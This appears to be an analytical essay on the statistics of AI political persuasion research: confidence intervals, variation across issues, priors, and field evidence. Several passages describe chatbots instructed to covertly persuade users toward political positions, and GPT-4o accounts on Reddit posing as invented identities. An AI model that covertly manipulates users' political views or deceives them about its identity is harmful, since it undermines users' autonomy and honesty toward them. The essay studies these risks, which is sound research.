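The effect may also depend on timing. About 24% of those who took the final survey had, in the previous 24 hours, written something that gave the chatbot an opening to persuade them. In that subgroup the covert effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure, and about 0.14 SD among people the chatbot reached. Among those who had given it an opening in the previous seven days, the covert effect was 0.059 SD. Each argument may have a noticeable effect that soon wears off, in which case a company would do best to concentrate its efforts just before polling day. The interval for the 24-hour effect runs from 0.03 to 0.17 SD, and its upper end, nearly 6 scale points, is above the lenient threshold.

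The researchers devised this analysis after seeing their data, and they warn against reading it as causal. EMEA cautions that groups defined by what people do during a trial can produce severe bias. That risk is smaller here because the researchers selected participants in all three groups by what the participants themselves wrote, and the hidden instruction didn't change how often openings arose. But people with a recent opening are likely to be frequent users, and the effect was larger among those who had used the platform most before the experiment. The 24-hour figure may therefore reflect differences between people more than how recently they heard an argument.

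### What a company could do differently

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas like basic income, so few people had to go against their party to agree. Economic topics also gave the chatbot more openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers also paid people to use the chatbot regularly. A chatbot used to change unpaid users' votes on immigration would have far fewer openings and meet more resistance.

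Other features of the experiment also limited the chatbot's influence. Its instructions restricted persuasion to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The researchers estimated that each participant had about 18 conversations that offered an opportunity to bring up basic income, and the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of those. A less restricted version could have argued several times as often. The researchers changed only the instructions and did not post-train the model for persuasion, which other experiments show can increase a model's effect considerably. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they had signed a consent form saying that they might encounter persuasive content. Most of them also stayed with DeepSeek, and only 28% ever tried Claude.

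In September, the researchers added a daily news story and suggested conversation topics, chosen because they tended to lead to basic income. All three groups got these features, so the comparison stayed fair, but the features created more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. They were in place for less than three of the eight weeks, though, and a company that ran them from the start would have had even more chances.

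Velez and colleagues argue that a company couldn't have its chatbot push users much harder without losing customers. People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). When the researchers rewrote 437 covert replies using the openly persuasive instruction, a model trained to predict users' preferences rated the new versions lower.

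This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The differences in opinion were small and barely significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Actual use didn't fall detectably, with the covert group sending 4 fewer messages per person over the eight weeks (interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more). Being noticed slightly more often may also not deter a company or government that cares enough about an election.

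### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude in their abstract that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies". Near the end of the paper, they say that their findings don't mean AI persuasion is harmless, and that "effects of this size could matter in a close election".

Both statements can be true, because they compare the covert effect with different things. Applying the 21 points from the open conversation to every chatbot user would greatly overestimate the effect of covert persuasion. Simon and Tadepalli (2026) make similar points about the gap between studies and ordinary life in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* But the true figure could still be high enough to matter, and the experiment can't exclude an effect of 3.7 points.

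The abstract's claim is also about the risk from AI in general, whereas the experiment tested only one route, in which a chatbot brings up an issue that its user hadn't asked about. When a user asks about a candidate, the chatbot doesn't have to raise the subject itself. Such conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. They add that people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to sway.

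Still, a biased chatbot would have much more opportunity to argue in those conversations than in a chat about household budgets. The social media test was the researchers' closest test of this situation, and its hidden slant had about five times the effect that eight weeks of passing remarks had on views of basic income.

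## How far does a null result reach beyond what was tested?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in who took part and which group they were assigned to. If researchers find that tailoring adds at most 0.9 scale points, that limit applies only to the model, prompt, format, issues, outcome question and kind of participant they tested. A real campaign will differ in most of these, which can add much more uncertainty than sampling error does.

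### Models and prompts

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues had four models argue about immigration or the minimum wage with 4,933 people, always against the participant's existing view, and showed another 1,224 an unrelated video for comparison. They randomly assigned each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows how much each model changed the share of people who held the position it argued for, in percentage points.

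| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, Claude's effect was more than 1.5 times Grok's. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude led by 6.0 points (2.1 to 9.9 at the widest). But the ranking depends on the prompt, since GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the other.

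Averaged over the models, the facts-and-evidence prompt made no detectable difference, but it had large effects in opposite directions on some of them. When the models argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, the prompt raised Grok 4's persuasive effect by 7.0 points and cut GPT-5's by 6.8. The average change across those two models was only about 0.1 points.

The same prompt had added 2.3 scale points in the British study. Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of models explains much of the disagreement. They also found almost no link between a conversation's use of sources and numbers and how much the participant's view changed, although they did not randomly assign the number of sources. The theory that information is what persuades people may therefore fit some models better than others.

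Null results about models also go out of date. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only matched a human video on college tuition, but four newer models outperformed a shorter human video, with an effect of 20.3 percentage points compared with 13.5. The difference was 6.8 points (widest interval 3.7 to 9.9). A null result for one model and one prompt usually understates the risk, because a campaign can try several models and prompts and use the best.

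### One message or a conversation

In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 scale points more than a 200-word message from GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Both differences are about three times the strict threshold, so an upper bound from an experiment with fixed messages doesn't carry over to chatbots.

The size of the gap isn't fixed either, since Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation.

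A comparison between two persuaders may carry over to new settings better than the effect of either one. Hackenburg and Margetts got a null result for tailoring in fixed messages and suggested that personal data might help more in a conversation. In the British conversations it added only 0.43 points, so the null result has held up fairly well there.

Conversation experiments can also exaggerate the risk. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion with a chatbot unless someone paid them, and the covert chatbot's small effect in everyday use supports that doubt.

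### Issues with no room to move

None of the messages about renewable energy in the microtargeting experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts had a detectable effect. This was probably a ceiling effect, because support was extremely high to begin with, and people who are already near the top of a scale from 0 to 100 can't move much further up.

When no message can change anyone's mind on an issue, an experiment on that issue can't show which messages are better. Suppose tailoring adds 2 points of support on three issues and nothing on a fourth, where support is already as high as it can go. The average gain is 1.5 points. Recruiting more people would narrow the confidence interval around 1.5, but wouldn't move the estimate closer to the 2 points a campaign could gain by choosing one of the other three issues.

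Averages that weight each issue by its precision can make this worse. When nearly everyone gives similar answers on an issue, its standard error is small, so it counts for more. The p-values in the microtargeting experiment imply that renewable energy had about 32% of the weight rather than 25%. With that weight, the 2-point gain in the example would shrink to less than 1.4 points.

The ceiling doesn't explain the null result for tailoring, though. Tailored messages did 1.6 points worse than generic ones in a simple average over all four issues, and 1.9 points worse when renewable energy is excluded.

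Researchers can avoid ceilings by choosing issues with moderate support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for the first ten issues in the British study. Some go further and pick issues on which people are easy to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used new issues on which few people have firm opinions, such as the salaries of college athletes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 of the British study's issues, on which AI had moved people by 10.1 to 21.3 points. The average conversation in that study moved people by 9.4 points.

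Effects measured on such issues overstate the risk for politics in general. When a study finds no difference between messages on these issues, that result deserves more trust than usual, because any difference had a good chance of showing up.

### Counting issues as well as people

Nobody worries about AI persuasion only on the handful of issues that researchers happened to test. To learn about issues in general, we have to treat the tested ones as a sample, just as we do with people. The standard error then has two parts:

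*SE* = √(sampling variance + *τ*²/*k*)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect across issues, and *k* is the number of issues. Adding participants reduces only the first part.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much the second part can matter. Chen and colleagues measured its effect for both sides of both issues:

| What Claude argued | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
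|---|---|---|
| Against in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 | 2.3 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 16.2 | 1.5 |
| For a higher minimum wage | 20.1 | 3.9 |

The average is 18.7. Its sampling variance is the sum of the four squared standard errors divided by 16, about 1.75, which gives a standard error of 1.3. The researchers estimate *τ* at about 10 points, so the variation between the four cases adds 10²/4 = 25 to the variance. This brings the total to 26.75 and the standard error to 5.2. Their own calculation, with slightly different weights, gives 5.1.

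| What the interval covers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The average over these four cases | 1.3 | 16.1 to 21.3 |
| Issues in general, as published | 5.1 | 8.7 to 28.6 |
| Issues in general, with the multiplier for four cases (3.18) | 5.1 | 2.5 to 34.9 |

Doubling the number of participants would cut the standard error only from 5.2 to 5.1. Spreading the same participants over 20 issues would cut it to about 2.6.

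Even the widest of these intervals may be too narrow. The four cases cover only two issues, and four numbers are far too few to estimate *τ* well. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the real *τ* could range from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

The same arithmetic can make a null result less reassuring. Suppose the estimated advantage for tailoring is 0.1 scale points with a standard error of 0.4, which puts the top of the interval at 0.9, just below the strict threshold. If the result comes from four issues, and the true advantage varies between issues with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error becomes √(0.16 + 0.56) = 0.85. With the multiplier of 3.18, the interval then reaches 2.8.

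That example uses the variation in the advantage, which is often smaller than the variation in the effects because an issue that is easy for one model tends to be easy for another. Claude's advantage over Grok 4 in the four cases was 2.2, 12.3, 6.0 and 6.8 points. The standard deviation of those figures is about 4 points, compared with 10 for Claude's effects.

Persuasion experiments sample messages as well as people. In the study of model size, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for differences between models and issues. If a researcher tests a persuader with three messages, chance variation in which three are used adds a standard error of about 2 points, no matter how many people read them. Conversations mostly avoid this problem because the model writes something new for each person.

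A confidence interval that leaves out the variation between issues and messages is too narrow, which can make a null result look too conclusive or a large effect look too general.

### Did the treatment reach people?

A null result is evidence about a strategy only if participants received it. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants assigned to the human video against raising the minimum wage saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers noticed, moved those participants into the control group, and instead used an estimate of the video's effect from their earlier experiment. Adjusted for differences between the two samples, that estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the AI models.

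If nobody had noticed the delivery failure, the video would have seemed to have no effect, and the AI's measured lead would have been nearly 14 points rather than about 8. A delivery failure in the human group therefore makes AI look more dangerous than it is, while a failure in the AI group has the opposite effect.

Partial failures to tailor messages are harder to spot. If only half of the messages meant to be tailored actually are, an upper bound of 0.9 points for the whole group corresponds to an upper bound of 1.8 points for tailoring itself.

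Researchers can check whether a model followed its prompt by examining what it wrote. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations, and a human assistant reviewed 100 of them. The facts-and-evidence prompt made the models cite more sources and numbers, so its lack of an overall benefit wasn't because the models ignored it.

Researchers can also ask participants what they experienced. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to act, such as stirring up emotion or helping someone make a concrete plan. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was supposed to produce. On the whole, the strategies worked as intended, with the emotional one producing mostly emotion and the planning one mostly plans. The equivalent check in the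 microtargeting experiment found only a slight difference between tailored and generic messages, so that experiment's null result is weaker evidence about tailoring done well.

A third check is whether the same set-up can change opinions at all. Velez and colleagues used their social media test for this, and it showed that their chatbot could shift attitudes without saying it was trying to.

### Opinions and actions

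Most of the null results concern attitudes, but the harm people fear comes from what voters do. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked with a model for about seven minutes about one of ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

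The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. People in the first experiment also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation.

The conditions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The researchers conclude that attitude experiments may be a poor guide to behaviour.

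These correlations are themselves imprecise null results. With 15 conditions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Sampling error in each condition's effects also pulls the correlation towards zero. The experiments therefore don't rule out a fairly strong link between attitudes and actions.

The results for single strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of any strategy. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Some strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition (the smallest effect was 0.02 standard deviations), but all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. If the experiment had measured only attitudes, the result would have been null for a strategy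 that got about one extra person in six to sign.

The likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A campaign needs to turn out its supporters as well as change its opponents' minds, so a chatbot that shows no effect on attitudes may still help with the first.

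A measured change in attitudes can also overstate the danger, because people may change their minds and do nothing about it. Signing a petition during a paid survey takes little effort, and nobody knows whether the same conversations would get people to vote.

Attitude effects also fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the British study retained 36% to 42% of the original effect, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. If two persuaders' effects both fade at this rate, a 1-point difference between them on the day becomes about 0.4 points a month later. But two persuaders that tie on the day could differ later if one's effect lasts longer, and few researchers follow people long enough to find out.

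### Who takes part

Most of these experiments recruit through Prolific, and researchers usually exclude anyone who fails an attention check. People paid to read carefully will probably change their views more than people scrolling on a phone, so the measured effects overstate persuasion in ordinary life. Excluding careless respondents still makes sense, because people who click at random make every treatment look equally weak.

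The political make-up of the sample matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average conversation in the British study moved people by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A sample full of people who already agree will make a persuader look weak. The liberal lean of the microtargeting sample may have contributed to the ceiling effect on renewable energy.

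Even two samples from the same website can produce different estimates. In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, the video against raising the minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 points. When they reweighted those results to match the participants of August 2025, the estimate fell to 5.9, even though the two groups differed only slightly, on average, in age, politics and other characteristics.

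Hackenburg and colleagues are less worried about their own sample, because weighting it to match the British census on age, sex and education left their main results essentially unchanged. They also cite evidence that effects among online survey workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples, and argue that comparisons between persuaders should carry over even if the size of the effects doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of null results about tailoring or model size. It helps less with forecasting how many voters a chatbot would persuade, because people in representative samples have also agreed to take a survey.

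## Can wider evidence justify a low-risk reading when the interval is wide?

A confidence interval uses only the data from one experiment, so someone who knows how persuasion usually works may reasonably think an effect near the top of a wide interval is much less likely than one near the middle. If campaign research has rarely found a message that does much better than the rest, a noisy result near zero probably reflects a small effect. People who make this argument can add that chatbots have been available for years without visibly swinging an election.

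### Small effects from advertising and canvassing

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. In 59 experiments with the same design, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The average campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.1. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and the researchers found little sign that party, timing or sponsor mattered.

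Field experiments in real campaigns look even more reassuring. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones, and its best estimate of the effect on candidate choice is zero. In the last two months before a general election, the estimated effect was 0.58 percentage points (−0.50 to 1.66) for personal contact, such as canvassing, and 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83) for impersonal contact, such as mail and advertisements. The upper bound for impersonal contact is below even the strict threshold of 1 point.

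But both bodies of evidence contain larger effects. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effect on candidate favourability varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.07, or 1.8 scale points, more than the average effect. When they split the audience by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state, the standard deviation rose to 0.15, or 3.8 scale points. An effect two standard deviations above average would be almost 9 scale points, though the groups are small and the estimate of the spread in effects is uncertain.

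The researchers ran four tests of whether effects were the same everywhere. Three were non-significant, which the researchers rightly say doesn't prove the effects are equal. The fourth, on favourability in the split audience, rejected equality (p = 0.0002). *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects one of the non-significant p-values from 0.96 to 0.096.

A campaign can only use variation it can predict. Party and battleground residence didn't predict it well, but experiments might. Working America, the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's studies, tested its message early in the 2016 campaign to find out who responded. According to *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), this gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. However, Kalla and Broockman measured this without random assignment, and they warn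 in their longer paper that such exceptions may be flukes.

### How much the prior decides

Bayesian statistics can combine earlier evidence with a new result. A prior describes how likely someone thinks each possible effect is before seeing the data, and the posterior describes how likely they should think it is afterwards. We can apply this to the microtargeting experiment, where the difference between accurately and falsely targeted messages was 1.71 scale points, with a standard error of about 1.19.

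Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of *P*. The posterior is then also a bell curve. Its mean is the estimate *d* multiplied by a weight *w*, and its standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by √*w*, where

*w* = *P*² / (*P*² + *SE*²)

A sceptic who expects differences between messages to be small might choose a *P* of 1. The weight is then 1/(1 + 1.42) = 0.41, so the posterior mean is 0.41 × 1.71, or about 0.7 points. The true difference has a 97.5% probability of being below 0.7 + 1.96 × 1.19 × √0.41, or about 2.2 points. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 4.1 points.

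The table compares this prior with two others. For the middle one, *P* is about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2), the typical difference between two randomly chosen advertisements given the 1.8-point spread that Coppock and colleagues found.

| Prior | *P* | 97.5% bound before the data | Posterior mean | 97.5% bound after the data | Probability of a difference above 1 point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
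| Sceptical | 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16%, then 35% |
| Two random advertisements | 2.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 34%, then 64% |
| Loose | 3 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 37%, then 67% |

All three bounds meet the lenient threshold of 5 points, and none meets the strict one. For the sceptic, the data more than doubled the probability of a difference above 1 point and slightly raised the upper bound. If anything, the experiment should have worried the sceptic a little, and they remain fairly reassured because they thought the risk was very low to begin with.

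A prior of 1 isn't unreasonable here, because the 1.71 points are an average over thousands of messages, and averages vary less than single advertisements do. Other experiments with language models also point to small gains. Personal data made British conversations 0.43 points more persuasive, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring. But those experiments compared tailored messages with generic ones, not with messages based on wrong data. A sceptic who centred the prior on 0.43 and kept the same *P* would get a posterior mean of about 1.0 and an upper bound of about 2.5.

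Better data would reduce the disagreement. If the published analysis counted the control group's sampling error twice, the correct standard error is about 0.71. The sceptical prior then gives a mean of 1.1 and a bound of 2.3, and the loose one gives 1.6 and 3.0. This puts the two bounds 0.7 points apart, compared with 1.5 under the published standard error.

A low-risk reading of a wide interval can be legitimate, but whoever offers it should state the prior and its source. Choosing the prior after seeing the result creates the same problem as choosing the threshold afterwards. A reader who uses a prior to discount worrying results should also discount imprecise reassuring ones.

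### Do chatbots behave like advertisements and canvassers?

The sceptical prior works much less well for differences between models. With a *P* of 1, a difference of 3.5 points or more in either direction should turn up about once in 2,000 comparisons. Yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, differed by at least that much, and researchers had made only a handful of comparisons. Evidence about advertisements with an average effect of 1.2 points is of little use for predicting how much two persuaders will differ when their effects are around 10 points.

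Chatbots in recent election trials also had larger effects than advertisements had in earlier experiments. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbot conversations about Harris and Trump moved candidate preference by 2–3 scale points, about twice the average in the 2016 advertising experiments. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from video advertisements.

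People may also respond differently to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to change an AI's mind. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the effect may be weaker in politics, but the finding is a reason not to assume that results from canvassing carry over to language models.

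However, Kalla and Broockman's results are a reason for caution in relying on chatbot experiments, because an effect measured early may be gone by election day. Canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 percentage points, measured soon afterwards in late summer. By election day the effect was −0.2 points. Two other studies found the same pattern for mail and television advertising. Kalla and Broockman think that voters return to their party as election day approaches, once they have heard everything the campaigns have to say.

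The chatbot trials and the field experiments may not conflict. A third of the effect on candidate preferences lasted a month. If the same share of the 2.13-point rise in Harris's stated vote lasted that long, about 0.7 points would remain, which is well inside Kalla and Broockman's interval for personal contact.

The canvassing evidence can also be scaled to estimate AI's effect. In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI was about 1.86 times as persuasive as professional canvassers. If that ratio held in a real general election, Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.58 percentage points for personal contact would become about 1.1 for AI, and the top of their interval would rise from 1.7 to about 3.1. This calculation is rough because the contest was about British policy issues and the field experiments were about American candidates. The best guess is modest, but an effect at the upper end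 could still decide a close race.

The field experiments are much less reassuring about elections without party labels, such as primaries and ballot measures, than the headline estimate of zero suggests. Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 percentage points, measured a week later, and Kalla and Broockman also found clear effects in ballot measure campaigns. Many of AI's largest measured effects are likewise on policy questions where people have no strong party cue.

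### What would persuasion in the wild look like?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He expects scarce attention and settled views to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, however persuasive the models become in experiments.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into the real world. Participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't feel strongly about the subject, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, so he calls this "easy-mode persuasion". He then looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds none:

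- In the 2026 midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily.
- Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican AI advertising should have produced an error in the other direction.
- One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them.
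- OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

The texting result is the most informative because it measures reach directly. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply. According to Tadepalli, 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 21 percentage points, as one open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain about 360 votes, or 0.4% of the voters it texted. This is only one campaign, but it supports Simon's point that attention is the bottleneck for anyone who has to contact strangers.

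The election results are far weaker evidence, because nobody could detect an effect of 1 point in them. If AI advertisements had won Republicans an extra 1% of voters after the final polls, the polling error would have been a point or two larger without those advertisements. Republicans might have lost by more without AI, but nobody knows what the error would have been. The advertisements were also fixed messages made with AI, so even if they were proven to have failed, we would learn little about conversations.

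A rough power calculation shows how much data it would take. Suppose AI persuades 1% of the voters it reaches to switch sides and reaches 20% of the electorate. The margin then moves by 0.4 points. Suppose also that the gap between the polls and the result varies from race to race with a standard deviation of 4 points. An analyst who compared races with and without AI campaigning would need

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 4 / 0.4)² ≈ 1,570 races of each kind

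for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The House of Representatives has 435 seats. With a more realistic 50 races of each kind, the smallest effect the analyst would probably detect is a shift of 5.6 percentage points among the people reached, which is above the lenient threshold. Even that assumes campaigns choose at random where to use AI, and they don't.

Researchers can get much better evidence when they control who sees what. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned advertisements to voting precincts, with more than 1.1 million views in total, and estimated a small effect on vote share with fairly high precision. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues also had a control group, which makes it much better evidence about everyday chatbot use than the midterm results.

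Evidence from influence operations is also limited because observers can count only the operations that somebody catches. Models were also weaker in 2024, when OpenAI published the first of these reports. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on Reddit that looks like a counterexample to Tadepalli's claim. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better at this than about 98% of users, sometimes by inventing an identity such as a trauma counsellor. People on that forum want to hear counterarguments, so this is still fairly easy persuasion, but it happened outside a lab, and the accounts looked like ordinary users.

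Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader. That is a reasonable guess about AI persuasion in general, but it can't establish an upper bound of 1 point, because an effect of that size would also appear to have no real-world impact.

Monitoring advertisements and bots also misses people who come to a chatbot with a question. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the results of Washington Post tests of how chatbots answered questions about the election. ChatGPT cited a single website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man ran the site, which he had built with AI to influence such answers. Nobody has measured whether the answers changed anyone's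 vote, but he didn't have to attract voters himself, because they were already using the chatbots.

### How the wording gets firmer

Reassuring results tend to lose their qualifications as people retell them. Sometimes this starts in the paper itself, as with the figure caption in the microtargeting study. The University of Oxford's announcement of that result, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, accurately reported that tailored and generic messages were "not statistically different" in aggregate. It then suggested that the influence of language models may lie in their generic messages rather than their ability to tailor them. This goes from not detecting a difference to making a claim about where the models' influence comes from.

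The announcement was still fairly careful. It quoted both of Hackenburg's possible explanations, that tailoring text isn't very effective or that GPT-4 couldn't do it well when used in this way. Only the first would give lasting reassurance, and a reader who remembers just that tailoring doesn't work has forgotten the second.

Bocconi University's announcement of the model-size study described the ceiling more firmly as it went on. It began with "we may be hitting the ceiling" for a single message, and later said "if we know the ceiling, we can prepare". For models ten times larger, it gave the forecast from the curve that levels off, a gain of under 1 point, and called this "hardly a game-changer". It left out the straight-line forecast from the same data, which is about 2.9 points. It also said that a swing of 5 points can decide elections. The straight line predicts a gain larger than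 that for models a hundred times larger.

Commentators then draw conclusions from results like these. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) took early experiments to suggest that language models' greatest potential was to produce persuasive content cheaply at "a roughly human level", not to make campaign messages much better. It limited this claim to the present, and by 2026 newer models were beating professional canvassers. In a single essay, Tadepalli goes from "no evidence" of AI persuasion in the real world to concluding that it doesn't happen. The same thing happened with advertising research. Yale's announcement of the 59 experiments was titled *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), although in it Coppock explained that the effects could decide a close election.

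Secondhand reports can also overstate alarming results. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reported that Lin and colleagues' chatbot moved support by nearly four points in the American trials, but that figure seems to be for likely Trump voters only.

An accurate summary doesn't have to be much longer. For microtargeting, it could say that on the four issues tested, GPT-4's tailored messages were on average 1.4 scale points less persuasive than generic ones, with an interval from 3.6 points less to 0.9 points more. It should add that the study tested only one way of tailoring messages with demographic and political data, and that a gain of nearly 3 points remains possible across issues in general.

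Among the models tested, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 scale points. Making the largest models a hundred times bigger could add about 1 point or about 6, depending on which curve correctly describes the trend.
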